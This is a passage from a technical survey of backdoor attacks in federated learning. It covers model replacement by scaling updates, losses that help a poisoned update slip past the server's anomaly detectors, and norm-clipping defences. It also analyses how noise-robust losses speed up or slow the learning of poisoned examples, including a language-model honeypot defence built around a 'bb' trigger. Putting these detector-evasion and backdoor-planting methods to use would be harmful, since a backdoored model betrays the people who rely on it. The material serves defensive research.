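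Besides scaling their updates, the malicious clients trained differently from honest ones. On CIFAR-10 they made six passes over their data with a falling learning rate, while honest clients made two passes at a higher rate. In the next-word task, an honest client computes cross-entropy at every word of a 64-word sequence, but the malicious client computed it only at the last word of the trigger sentence, so its loss excluded ordinary word prediction. Its learning rate, a tenth of the honest clients' rate, helped keep the model close to the one it had received. The paper does not compare this last-word loss with the ordinary one, so its effect is unknown.

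A test that varied only the scaling factor $\gamma$ gives better evidence about the effect of scaling. In the next-word task, backdoor accuracy increased with $\gamma$ and reached 100% at the full factor of 100. It was already high at smaller factors, and factors well above 100 did not ruin main-task accuracy. Since the backdoor task stayed the same, scaling very probably caused the increase.

The pixel-pattern attacker needed 20,000 correctly labelled images, whereas malicious clients in the semantic attacks trained on 640, the same number as other clients. With fewer than 20,000, the attacker's model labelled most inputs as birds. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so few real clients could hold such a large share.

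### A loss that penalises unusual models

A hundredfold multiplication makes an update easy to spot if the server can inspect it. To get past such a check, Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed "constrain-and-scale", which trains the malicious model on

$$L_{\text{model}} = \alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{ano}}$$

and then scales the result. $L_{\text{class}}$ is cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector, for example by its distance from the current shared model. The attacker must know or guess what the detector measures.

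When the mixing weight $\alpha$ is 1, the penalty disappears, and the client trains only for accuracy on its clean and poisoned data. As $\alpha$ falls, the model looks more normal but has less freedom to learn the backdoor. At $\alpha = 0$ with a distance penalty, the loss is lowest when the client returns the shared model unchanged. The balance between the main task and the backdoor depends on the backdoor weight $\lambda$ inside $L_{\text{class}}$, not on $\alpha$.

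A one-dimensional example shows why a distance penalty may gain the attacker little. Let $d$ be the distance the client moves from the shared model, and suppose the classification loss is $(d-D)^2$, so that it is lowest at distance $D$. With a penalty of $d^2$, the client minimises

$$\alpha (d-D)^2 + (1-\alpha)\, d^2$$

and the minimum is at $d = \alpha D$. A stronger penalty gives a shorter update. But if the server accepts any update up to length $S$, the attacker will stretch its update to that length anyway, and the result is the same for every $\alpha$ above zero.

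Real models have many parameters, so the penalty can also change the direction of the update. Even so, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a simpler method worked better against detectors that measure only size. In "train-and-scale", the client trains without a penalty and then multiplies its update by

$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\lVert X - w_t \rVert}$$

to bring it exactly to the limit. They explain that unrestricted training makes the largest changes to the weights that matter most for the backdoor.

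The penalty helped against a detector that compared each submitted model's direction with the current shared model's. For this detector, $L_{\text{ano}}$ was one minus the cosine of the angle between the two models. Constrain-and-scale reached higher backdoor accuracy than train-and-scale while keeping the two models closely aligned. Both methods scale the update, so this comparison is good evidence that the loss made a difference. But it covers only one trigger sentence and a detector whose measure the attacker had included in the loss.

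### Alternating between the backdoor and stealth

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji and colleagues scale only the part of the update that serves the attack. Their main experiments use the same ten-client setup as their relabelling test, and the attacker wants the shared model to classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The attack uses no trigger, and they measure success by the model's confidence in the wrong answer for that picture, so the results are not comparable with an ASR.

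In the basic version, the malicious client trains only on the sandal with its false label and multiplies the update by ten. This works within a few rounds, but the client's own model becomes so bad at ordinary classification that a server checking accuracy would notice. The stealthy version adds two terms to the loss:

$$\beta\, L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{clean}} + \rho\, \lVert \Delta_a - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{prev}} \rVert$$

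$L_{\text{target}}$ is the loss on the sandal, $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on ordinary data, and $\bar{\Delta}_{\text{prev}}$ is the honest clients' combined contribution in the previous round. The attack used $\beta = 10$ and $\rho = 0.0001$. Multiplying a loss term by ten multiplies its contribution to a gradient step by ten. Scaling thus becomes a loss weight, equivalent to a backdoor weight of 10/11, or about 0.91, ignoring the distance term. With this loss, the malicious model came within ten percentage points of the shared model's accuracy in 10 of 15 rounds, whereas the basic attack never did.

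Alternating minimisation separates the two goals. The client takes a step that lowers the loss on the sandal and multiplies that step by $\beta$. It then takes ten steps on the stealth loss, which consists of the clean loss and the distance penalty, and repeats the cycle. The stealth steps, which the client does not multiply, repair the damage to ordinary accuracy. The resulting updates looked much like honest ones in accuracy and distance, but the attack took effect more slowly. The table gives the shared model's confidence in "sneaker", with and without a correction in which the attacker assumes that honest clients will repeat their last combined update.

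| Round | Basic | Basic, corrected | Alternating | Alternating, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

When the task was predicting income from census data, the basic attack lowered main-task accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. Alternating minimisation kept it at 84%, with the model's confidence in the wrong answer at around 0.7.

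Against Krum, the rule that keeps a single update, the basic and alternating-minimisation attacks both scaled their updates by a factor of two, so the difference in their results came from how the client trained, including its loss. Krum chose the basic attacker's update in 34 of 40 rounds, and the shared model's main-task accuracy became extremely low. It chose the alternating attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the shared model still learned its main task. When the aggregation rule was instead the median of each parameter, the basic attack worked and alternating minimisation did not, so training for stealth can also make the backdoor fail.

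Bhagoji and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of scaling through the loss alone. The client minimised the sandal loss of the model it expected *after* averaging, $w_t + \Delta_a/10$. In principle this has the same solution as training first and multiplying by ten. But the gradient with respect to $\Delta_a$ is ten times smaller and the update must be ten times as large, so plain gradient descent needs about a hundred times as many steps at the same learning rate. The method reached its goal in only 4 of 10 rounds and took about 2,000 steps per round, four times as many as an honest client. Multiplying the finished update took less computation and worked better.

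The contribution of the distance penalty is less clear. Alternating minimisation with only the clean loss made the distribution of weight changes somewhat more like an honest client's, and adding the penalty gave the closest match. This comparison does not measure how much the penalty reduces attack success.

The two groups disagree about scaling the whole update. Bhagoji and colleagues report that multiplying the whole update from a client with relabelled data harms the shared model, and argue that model replacement fails before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that boosting only the backdoor makes the model forget it quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. A test with 100 clients gives this reply some support, since the single attacker missed most rounds and the wrong answer repeatedly appeared and disappeared. But the two attacks had different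 targets and training settings, and neither paper compares them under the same conditions.

### Limiting the size of updates

Norm clipping works directly against scaling. If the server limits each update to length $M$ and averages $m$ of them equally, one malicious client can move the shared model by at most $M/m$. Full replacement requires a move of length $\lVert X - w_t \rVert$, so it is possible only if

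$$M \geq m\,\lVert X - w_t \rVert$$

An attacker that trains within the limit has to fit the backdoor into a much smaller change.

Sun and colleagues had already stopped a scaled attack on EMNIST by limiting the norm of updates to 3. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested norm limits more widely, on handwritten digits with 30 clients per round and on CIFAR-10 with 40. Without a limit, one client could insert a backdoor in one round by scaling its update 30-fold for digits or 100-fold for CIFAR-10. Limits of 4 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 stopped this, even for three kinds of attack that adapted to the limit. One kept the update small throughout training, another changed only weights that honest clients rarely alter, and the third simulated future rounds.

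An attacker present in every round was harder to stop. Without a limit, the attacker kept backdoor accuracy above 95% for digits and above 80% for CIFAR-10. Limits of 1 and 5 prevented this with hardly any loss of main-task accuracy, as long as the targets were common inputs, such as ordinary 7s.

Lycklama and colleagues tested how much an attacker still gains from controlling its training under a norm limit. They compared the attack that simulates future rounds, a form of model poisoning, with relabelling alone, which is data poisoning. At every share of malicious clients they tried, relabelling reached at least 60% of the other attack's backdoor accuracy. They conclude that a limit can leave model poisoning little better than data poisoning. A gap of up to 40% is still substantial, but much smaller than the gap Bagdasaryan and colleagues found without a limit, where data poisoning needed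 20 times as many clients as model poisoning on CIFAR-10.

Rare inputs weaken this defence, as they did in the relabelling attack of Wang and colleagues. With an attacker in every round and a norm limit in place, backdoors on rare inputs reached 50% accuracy after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for CIFAR-10, while those on common inputs stayed below 10%. Adding a pixel pattern to common inputs made them behave like rare ones, raising backdoor accuracy by more than 85% for digits and 25% for CIFAR-10. Many backdoor studies use such patterns, so a norm limit that stops a green-car backdoor may not stop the backdoors in those studies.

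Wang and colleagues' experiments with rare inputs also suggest that scaling is not always necessary. They trained a malicious client with projected gradient descent, which moves the client's model back whenever it goes beyond a set distance from the shared model. With one attacker every ten rounds and a carefully tuned distance, this method got past every defence they tried, including norm clipping, whether or not the client also scaled its update. The training algorithm enforced the distance limit, so the client needed no penalty in its loss.

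Several attackers can also work together. In a next-word test with 1,000 participants per round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that 50 attackers could still insert some backdoors despite clipping and added noise. Limits tight enough to stop them greatly reduced main-task accuracy. In Lycklama and colleagues' digit experiments, the attack's success rate was almost zero when up to 6.6% of the selected clients were malicious, but exceeded 50% when 26.7% were. *MPAF* (2022) found that clipping also failed against large numbers of fake clients, although those clients were meant to lower overall accuracy rather than insert a backdoor.

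The right limit depends on the data and the stage of training. In Lycklama and colleagues' digit experiments, a limit of 10 was too loose to stop the attacks, while 0.1 slowed honest training. *SparseFed* warns that attackers gain an advantage when honest updates shrink late in training. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the limit at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates, which stopped attacks on common inputs without slowing training. *FTA* (2023) instead used the average length after removing the largest and smallest updates. This weakened earlier attacks on three image datasets but failed on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer. Honest updates there had a length of 1.2 at round 10, against 0.3 for pictures of clothing, so the limit allowed larger malicious updates. More generally, Fenaux and colleagues point out that a rule loose enough for the model to learn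 will also accept a backdoor update close enough to the honest ones.

*RoFL* also presents a working system for cryptographic proofs of update length, which Sun and colleagues had left as an open problem. The server discards any update whose proof fails, and secure aggregation still hides the individual updates.

### Model replacement in 2026

*Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning* (Zhang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) states that clipping and similar defences have effectively mitigated straightforward scaling, but researchers still use the attack to test new defences. It is the main threat in *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker combines model replacement with a small patch trigger on images of handwritten digits and clothing, using ordinary cross-entropy with no anomaly penalty. In standard federated training,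 ASR came close to 100% when only one to three of the 100 clients were malicious.

That figure may overstate how well the attack hides a backdoor. The malicious clients trained only on triggered images, all labelled as class 0, and then scaled their updates to dominate the average. Similar training and scaling had wrecked the shared model in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Nakada and colleagues report ASR but not the shared model's main-task accuracy under attack, and a model that always outputs "0" would also score 100%. They also don't compare the attack with an unscaled one, which would show how much scaling added.

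Nakada and colleagues' defence limits how far a replaced model can spread, without restricting the size of updates. The server divides the clients into about 20 groups, trains a separate model for each, and has the models vote on every input. An attacker who replaces one group's model controls only one vote. They mix clients with different kinds of data in each group and compare this with random grouping. With eight malicious clients, mixed groups reduced the attack success rate by about 50% on images of digits and 40% on images of clothing. With ten or eleven, enough to reach half the groups, random grouping sometimes did better, because it happened to put several malicious clients in the same group, where they shared one vote.

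## What an outlier-suppressing loss does to a poisoned example

The attacks described so far train on cross-entropy, sometimes with extra terms. A client can instead use an outlier-suppressing loss, which gives less influence to examples the model fits badly. Researchers developed these losses for label noise, where some training labels are wrong by accident. A poisoned example also has a wrong label, so such a loss might stop a backdoor, depending on how much of the backdoor the model has already learned and which clients use the loss.

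### How each loss weights an example

Take any loss $\ell(p)$ that depends only on $p$, the probability the model gives to the training label. Softmax makes $p$ change at the rate $p(1-p)$ as the label's logit changes, so the gradient on that logit is $\ell'(p)\,p(1-p)$. For cross-entropy, $\ell'(p) = -1/p$ and the gradient is $-(1-p)$. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the example weight:

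$$w(p) = -p\,\ell'(p)$$

The example's "pull", meaning the size of the loss gradient with respect to the label's logit, is then $w(p)(1-p)$. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) uses a similar factorisation to show that, for many robust losses, each example's gradient has the same direction as under cross-entropy and differs only in size.

| Loss | Formula | Example weight |
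| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p$ | $1$ |
| Generalised cross-entropy | $(1-p^q)/q$ | $p^q$ |
| Mean absolute error | $1-p$ | $p$ |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | $-(1-a)\log p + a(1-p)$ | $1-a+ap$ |
| Truncated generalised cross-entropy | As above if $p>k$, otherwise constant | $p^q$ if $p>k$, otherwise $0$ |
| Cross-entropy with negative tilt $t$ | $\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\text{mean of } p^{\lvert t\rvert}\right)$ | $p^{\lvert t\rvert}$ divided by its mean over the data |

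Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed generalized cross-entropy as a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. The loss approaches cross-entropy as its parameter $q$ goes to 0 and equals mean absolute error at $q=1$. They used $q=0.7$ in most of their experiments because larger values resisted wrong labels better but slowed training.

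Mean absolute error sums the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which equals $2(1-p)$. The table omits the factor of 2 because it has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Zhang and Sabuncu wrote that this loss treats every example equally because its slope with respect to $p$ is constant. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, where they found that the gradient on the logits is largest at $p=0.5$. Both calculations are correct, but the logit gradient is more useful here. When a model is almost certain that a label is wrong, a small change in its logits hardly changes $p$, so a constant slope in $p$ has little effect on training.

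The truncated version goes further and removes an example from training while $p$ is below a cut-off $k$, which Zhang and Sabuncu set at 0.5. Symmetric cross-entropy is much milder because the weight it gives an example never falls below $1-a$. With $a=0.5$, a poisoned example at $p=0.01$ still gets about half the weight it would get under cross-entropy.

Tilting changes how the losses of separate examples combine. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss over $N$ examples with

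$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{t f_i}\right)$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Each example's share of the gradient is then proportional to $e^{t f_i}$, so with a negative $t$ it falls exponentially as the loss rises. If $f_i$ is cross-entropy, $e^{t f_i}$ equals $p_i^{\lvert t\rvert}$, the same power of $p$ as in generalised cross-entropy with $q = \lvert t\rvert$.

Unlike the weights in generalised cross-entropy, tilted weights always average 1 over the data. If a client holds only poisoned examples and the model fits them all equally badly, every weight is 1 and tilting suppresses nothing, whereas generalised cross-entropy would still shrink every gradient. A tilted loss can therefore suppress poisoned examples only if the client also holds examples that the model fits well. Li, Beirami and colleagues used $t=-2$ in their experiments with outliers, and noted that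 these outliers were random, not created by an attacker.

### From suppression to reinforcement

Suppose the model gives the correct label of a clean example $p=0.9$, and gives the target label of a poisoned example $p=0.01$. Cross-entropy pulls on the clean example with a strength of 0.10 and on the poisoned one with 0.99, almost ten times as much. For generalised cross-entropy with $q=0.7$, the pulls are

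$$0.9^{0.7} \times 0.1 \approx 0.093 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01^{0.7}\times 0.99 \approx 0.039$$

The clean example's pull has barely changed, while the poisoned example's pull is about 25 times smaller and is now less than half the clean example's. The table shows what happens as $p$ rises.

| $p$ | Cross-entropy | Generalised, $q=0.7$ | Mean absolute error | Truncated, $q=0.7$, $k=0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
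| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 | 0.093 |

By the time the poisoned example reaches $p=0.6$, its generalised cross-entropy pull has grown sevenfold to 0.28, three times that of the clean example. The peak comes where the derivative of $p^q(1-p)$ is zero:

$$q\,p^{q-1} - (q+1)\,p^q = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

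The peak is at about $p=0.41$ for $q=0.7$ and at $p=0.5$ for mean absolute error. Below the peak, each gain in $p$ increases the pull, which speeds up the next gain. The loss therefore slows a backdoor's learning at the start and reinforces it once the model has partly learned the backdoor. At any given $p$, the pull is still smaller than under cross-entropy, but the poisoned example's influence grows relative to its own earlier influence and to that of other examples the model still fits badly.

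We can measure the delay with the two-class calculation used earlier to show how cross-entropy training slows down. The logit difference now grows at the rate $p^q(1-p)$, and each stage needs the following amount of training.

| Rise in $p$ | Cross-entropy | Generalised, $q=0.7$ | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 2.5 | 30.5 | 94.9 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.1 | 8.4 | 13.3 |
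| 0.5 to 0.9 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 13.3 |

Nearly all the delay occurs while $p$ is below 0.1. Once $p$ passes 0.5, all three losses need similar amounts of training. An outlier-suppressing loss can thus delay the learning of a poisoned example for a long time, but it does little to remove a backdoor the model has already learned.

### Why a trigger differs from random label noise

These losses work against label noise because wrongly labelled examples tend to stay at a low $p$ while the model learns the others. Wang, Hua and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. A network trained with cross-entropy ended up fitting 75.0% of the wrong labels, compared with 8.1% for one trained with mean absolute error. The network trained with mean absolute error also fitted fewer of the correct labels, 74.3% compared with 96.2%.

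Ou and Zhang explain that clean examples produce similar gradients, which add up, while randomly mislabelled examples produce gradients that point in different directions. The model learns the clean examples faster, and a robust loss widens the gap by giving more weight to examples the model has begun to learn. In their experiments, the model unlearned some noisy examples because what it learned from clean data contradicted them.

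Poisoned examples lack this weakness because they share a trigger and a target label, so their gradients also add up. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine attacks on non-federated training with cross-entropy. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few epochs, and it fell even faster when there were more poisoned examples. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found the same pattern in most cases. With BadNets, a simple patch attack, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned examples than on clean ones, even though the model eventually learned the backdoor well.

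Wrong labels that follow a pattern are harder to suppress than random ones, even without a trigger. When Zhang and Sabuncu replaced 40% of CIFAR-10 labels at random, generalised cross-entropy raised test accuracy from 81.88% to 87.13%. When they changed labels between similar classes, such as birds to planes, with 40% probability, the same loss lowered accuracy from 80.11% to 76.74%. They suggest that the network may have given these plausible wrong labels a high probability. An attacker who relabels cars as trucks would benefit in the same way.

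Other researchers use generalised cross-entropy because it strengthens easy patterns. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) study data in which a superficial feature, such as the colour of a digit, nearly always matches the label. They train one network with this loss so that it relies on the superficial feature, then train a second network mainly on the examples the first gets wrong. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to backdoors in language models. They attach a small classifier to the model's lower layers, where triggers are easy to detect, and train it with generalised cross-entropy so that it absorbs the backdoor. When training the main model, they give little or no weight to examples that the classifier fits much better than the main model does.

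The same loss can therefore keep a backdoor out or let it in, depending on how easily the model learns the trigger. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports non-federated tests in which a small patch trigger, under generalised cross-entropy, had an attack success rate of 0.68% on CIFAR-10 but 98.84% on CIFAR-100.

Truncation has the same problem. Early in training, most clean examples are also below the cut-off, so Zhang and Sabuncu train on all the data before they start discarding examples (for the first 40 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10). If the model learns the trigger during that time, truncation will keep the poisoned examples and discard some difficult clean ones.

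### What the loss does on honest clients

On honest clients, which hold no poisoned examples, an outlier-suppressing loss can suppress any clean examples that would correct the backdoor. Suppose the shared model has learned to classify green cars as birds, and gives "car" a probability of only 0.05 on an honest client's photo of a green car. This low probability makes the photo an outlier under the loss, even though its label is correct. With cross-entropy, the gradient raising the "car" logit would have size 0.95. With generalised cross-entropy at $q=0.7$, it is only 0.12, about eight times smaller, and with the truncated loss it is zero. Before the attack, when the model gave "car" a probability of 0.9, switching from cross-entropy to generalised cross-entropy would have reduced the gradient only from 0.10 to 0.093.

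An outlier-suppressing loss on honest clients could therefore make a backdoor last longer. This prediction applies to attacks on inputs that honest clients also hold, such as the ordinary 7s in the EMNIST study by Sun and colleagues. The effect should be weaker for a backdoor triggered by an artificial patch, because honest data conflict with it only indirectly.

A prescribed loss could still help against an attacker who can only relabel data, but in model replacement and many other attacks, the attacker has more control. *FedTilt* (Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang, 2025) uses tilted losses against noisy or corrupted data on clients, not against attackers who choose their own loss.

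### What a malicious client would gain or lose

A malicious client might choose an outlier-suppressing loss itself, to keep its model accurate on clean data and its update small. Consider a batch of 64 examples, 20 of them poisoned, with $p=0.9$ on the clean examples and 0.01 on the poisoned ones. Adding up the sizes of the pulls gives

$$44 \times 0.10 + 20 \times 0.99 = 24.2$$

for cross-entropy, and

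$$44 \times 0.093 + 20 \times 0.039 \approx 4.9$$

for generalised cross-entropy with $q=0.7$. The total falls by a factor of five, and the poisoned examples' share of it drops from 82% to 16%. With 5 poisoned examples in the batch, their share would drop from 46% to about 3%. Gradients from different examples can cancel or reinforce one another, so these sums are only a rough guide to the size of the update. They do show that the client protects its clean fit and shrinks its update mostly by training less on the backdoor.

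Both advantages may be small. Cross-entropy's gradient on poisoned examples also shrinks as the client's model learns them, so they outweigh the clean examples only for a while. Earlier experiments that varied the amount of poisoned data often found that main-task accuracy fell only slightly, so a different loss could do little to improve it. A smaller update has no clear advantage if the server only limits length, because the server will shrink a longer cross-entropy update to the limit. At equal length, the cross-entropy update would contain more of the backdoor, at least at the start. An outlier-suppressing loss is more likely to help against a server that checks each client's accuracy or compares the directions of updates.

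The drawback is that the client may never learn the backdoor. The rest of this section uses simplified formulas to predict when that should happen. The experiments cited here do not test these predictions in federated training.

An outlier-suppressing loss should hinder the attacker more when the shared model starts with a lower probability $p$ for the target label on triggered inputs. Ou and Zhang's formula for how well an untrained network fits an average example implies, with typical settings, a $p$ of about 0.07 with ten classes and 0.006 with a hundred. An untrained network fits clean and poisoned examples equally badly, so the loss cannot favour the clean ones, and whichever the model learns first gains weight. Later in training, the model is usually confident about the true class and gives the target label very little probability. Backdoors inserted by model replacement tend to last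 longer when the attack comes late, but if a late attacker used one of these losses, the poisoned examples would at first have a weaker effect on training. A target label that resembles the true class, or a backdoor that survives from an earlier round, would raise the starting $p$, so the loss would hinder the attacker less.

**Share of poisoned examples.** The malicious client's own clean data can work against the backdoor, just as honest clients' data do. Let $s$ be the poisoned share of the batch, and suppose the clean examples lower the target logit on triggered inputs at a constant rate $c$. The backdoor grows on the client's copy only if

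$$s\,p^q(1-p) > c$$

With $c = 2/64$ and $s = 20/64$, the pull must exceed 0.1 for $p$ to rise. Under cross-entropy ($q=0$), $p$ rises from any low starting point until it settles at 0.9. With $q=0.7$, $p$ rises from a low starting point only if that point is above about 0.04. If $p$ starts at 0.01, the pull of 0.039 is too weak, and the client unlearns its own poisoned examples. If $p$ starts at 0.05, the pull is 0.117, and $p$ rises to about 0.89, nearly as high as under cross-entropy.

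Now suppose only 5 of the 64 examples are poisoned and $c$ is unchanged. The pull must exceed 0.4, but with $q=0.7$ it never rises above 0.32, so the backdoor fades from any starting point. Under cross-entropy, $p$ would still settle at 0.6. An attacker who uses an outlier-suppressing loss should therefore need a larger share of poisoned examples, which would sacrifice some of the main-task accuracy that the loss was meant to protect. A very distinctive trigger would lower $c$ and make both conditions easier to meet.

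**Local steps.** More local training gives the malicious client time to get through the slow early stage. Suppose ten clients are equally weighted, as in the earlier example, and each of the nine honest clients lowers the target logit by 0.1. The malicious client starts at $p=0.01$, and its clean data do not affect the backdoor. The two-class calculation gives these results for one round.

| Local training | Malicious client's loss | $p$ on its own copy | Change in the shared target logit |
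| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 units | Cross-entropy | 0.80 | +0.51 |
| 10 units | Generalised, $q=0.7$ | 0.016 | −0.04 |
| 50 units | Cross-entropy | 0.98 | +0.74 |
| 50 units | Generalised, $q=0.7$ | 0.89 | +0.58 |

The choice of loss determines whether the backdoor grows at all when local training is short, but makes only a modest difference when training is five times as long. Averaging moves the malicious client back towards a low $p$ before each new round, so the client may have to repeat the slowest part of its training. With 10 units per round, the attack in this example would make progress only if the shared model started slightly above $p=0.02$. Ou and Zhang found a related effect without federated training. On handwritten digits with random label noise, a model trained with mean absolute error resisted fitting the wrong labels at first but fitted them when training continued long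 enough.

The learning rate can have the same effect as extra steps. The largest possible pull is 1 for cross-entropy but only 0.32 for generalised cross-entropy with $q=0.7$. Ou and Zhang therefore rescale the losses they compare so that each has the same maximum. In the ten-unit example, raising the learning rate by the corresponding factor of 3.2 would turn the fall of 0.04 in the shared logit into a gain of about 0.17. Ou and Zhang also found that changing only the learning rate could make cross-entropy resist label noise. A test of the loss itself should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each loss and include cross-entropy with a lower backdoor weight $\lambda$, which also makes training favour the clean examples.

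**Non-IID data.** The malicious client's mix of classes changes both the starting $p$ and the opposing rate $c$. If the client holds mostly images of the target class, a few local steps on clean data will make its copy of the model predict that class more often. The poisoned examples' $p$ then rises towards the peak at $q/(1+q)$, and the loss starts to reinforce them. If the client has no clean examples of the target class, as could easily happen when each client holds only two of ten digits, ordinary training lowers the target logit on all its clean examples. The poisoned examples would then start at a lower $p$ and receive even less weight, whereas cross-entropy would give them more weight as $p$ fell.

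## Experiments that change the loss on poisoned data

No published federated experiment appears to compare cross-entropy with an outlier-suppressing loss on malicious clients while keeping everything else the same. This comparison seems to be missing for generalised and symmetric cross-entropy and for correntropy, a similarity measure that almost ignores distant values. It also seems to be missing for focal loss, which instead gives less weight to examples the model already fits well. A published test of a truncated, tilted or Huber-type loss is harder to rule out.

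Attackers mostly keep cross-entropy as the loss on poisoned data. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) describes it as the usual choice, and *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (2024) uses it in both parts of the malicious client's objective. The attack in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) keeps cross-entropy and adds other terms. *Robust Federated Learning* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses correntropy, but in the server's rule for combining models.

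The nearest federated test is in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020), where malicious clients trained on the negative of their usual loss, which did not help the backdoor. This result is weak evidence about robust losses, because negating a loss reverses every gradient, whereas an outlier-suppressing loss keeps the direction and shrinks some gradients more than others. Better evidence comes from non-federated training, where researchers have changed the loss without changing the poisoned data.

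### How long poisoned examples stay outliers

An outlier-suppressing loss can only block a backdoor while the model still fits the poisoned examples badly. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* found that this period was short. It poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a small network with cross-entropy. For six of the nine attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data. Of the three slower attacks, one overlays a wave pattern without changing any labels, and two work on the network's internal features.

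The paper concludes that models learn stronger attacks faster, but its comparison of attacks is weak evidence for this. The three slow attacks had the lowest success rates, at 88.52%, 99.13% and 99.46%. Only the one at 88.52% was clearly weaker than the other six, which all reached at least 99.76%. The attacks also differed in their triggers and labels. The paper has better evidence that models learn an attack faster when more of the data is poisoned, because that test used one patch trigger and changed only the poisoned share, from 1% to 5% and then 10%.

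These are averages, and some poisoned images kept a high loss. Clean images also reached low losses as training continued. After 20 passes with the patch trigger, only 26% of the lowest-loss images on CIFAR-10 were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random. On traffic signs, the figure was 89%.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* changes the loss to widen the gap between clean and poisoned images. Whenever the cross-entropy on an image drops below 0.5 ($p$ above about 0.61), training reverses the gradient and pushes the loss back up. The loss on most clean images stays near this threshold, while the loss on many poisoned images still falls below it because the trigger is so easy to learn. With this change, the 1% of images with the lowest loss were all poisoned. The rule is close to the opposite of truncated generalised cross-entropy, which ignores examples below $p=0.5$ and trains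 on the rest.

In the second stage, the method trains on all the images for another 60 passes, then spends 20 passes raising the loss on the isolated images while lowering it on the others. The attack success rate (ASR) of the patch fell from 100% to 3.04%, although nine-tenths of the poisoned images were still in the ordinary training set. Discarding the isolated images, about 500 in total, and retraining from scratch left ASR at 100%, so the defence depended on raising the loss on these images rather than just excluding them. Main-task accuracy rose slightly, from 85.43% to 86.11%, but this may be because the defence also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, which the undefended model did not.

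### Raising $q$ in the honeypot experiment

The clearest sign that an outlier-suppressing loss can help a model learn a backdoor comes from Tang and colleagues, who attached a small classifier, called a "honeypot", to the lower layers of a language model. They poisoned 5% of a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using the meaningless word "bb" as one of the triggers. In a preliminary test with cross-entropy, a similar classifier had overfitted the poisoned sentences after 300 steps, while its loss on clean ones stayed much higher. The lower layers hold plenty of information about individual words but little about what a sentence means.

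Tang and colleagues then trained the honeypot with generalised cross-entropy and raised $q$ from 0.1 to 0.7. At higher $q$, the honeypot learned the poisoned sentences sooner and had a higher loss on clean sentences. Very large values made training unstable, so they chose 0.5.

This seems odd, because generalised cross-entropy gives every example a smaller gradient than cross-entropy does, so a poisoned sentence trained alone should take longer to learn. The explanation is probably partly that the task has only two classes. An untrained classifier gives each label a probability of about 0.5, so the poisoned sentences never go through the long, slow stage of learning near $p=0.01$.

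The rest is probably due to the influence of poisoned sentences relative to clean ones. Suppose the honeypot has reached $p=0.8$ on a poisoned sentence and 0.55 on a clean one. Under cross-entropy the pulls are 0.20 and 0.45, so the poisoned sentence has 44% of the clean one's influence. With $q=0.7$ the pulls are about 0.17 and 0.30, which raises the figure to 58%. Both pulls are smaller, but that may hardly matter. Tang and colleagues used Adam in their preliminary test, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor therefore leaves the steps almost unchanged. If they also trained the honeypot with Adam, the only remaining effect would be the shift in influence towards the poisoned sentences.

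A malicious client using plain gradient descent would get this compensation only if it also raised its learning rate. The honeypot result is therefore good evidence that a larger $q$ favours whatever is easy for the model to learn, but weaker evidence that it speeds up a backdoor in general.

### A loss that becomes stricter during training

Li and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the missing federated experiment. They added a trigger to 100 randomly chosen training images (0.2% of the total), gave them the target label, and trained networks on the poisoned training set with three different losses. The trigger was either a small patch (local) or a pattern covering the whole image (global). Each figure is the average of three runs.

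| Data and trigger | Loss | Main-task accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, local | Cross-entropy | 93.39% | 99.91% |
| | Generalised cross-entropy | 92.41% | 0.68% |
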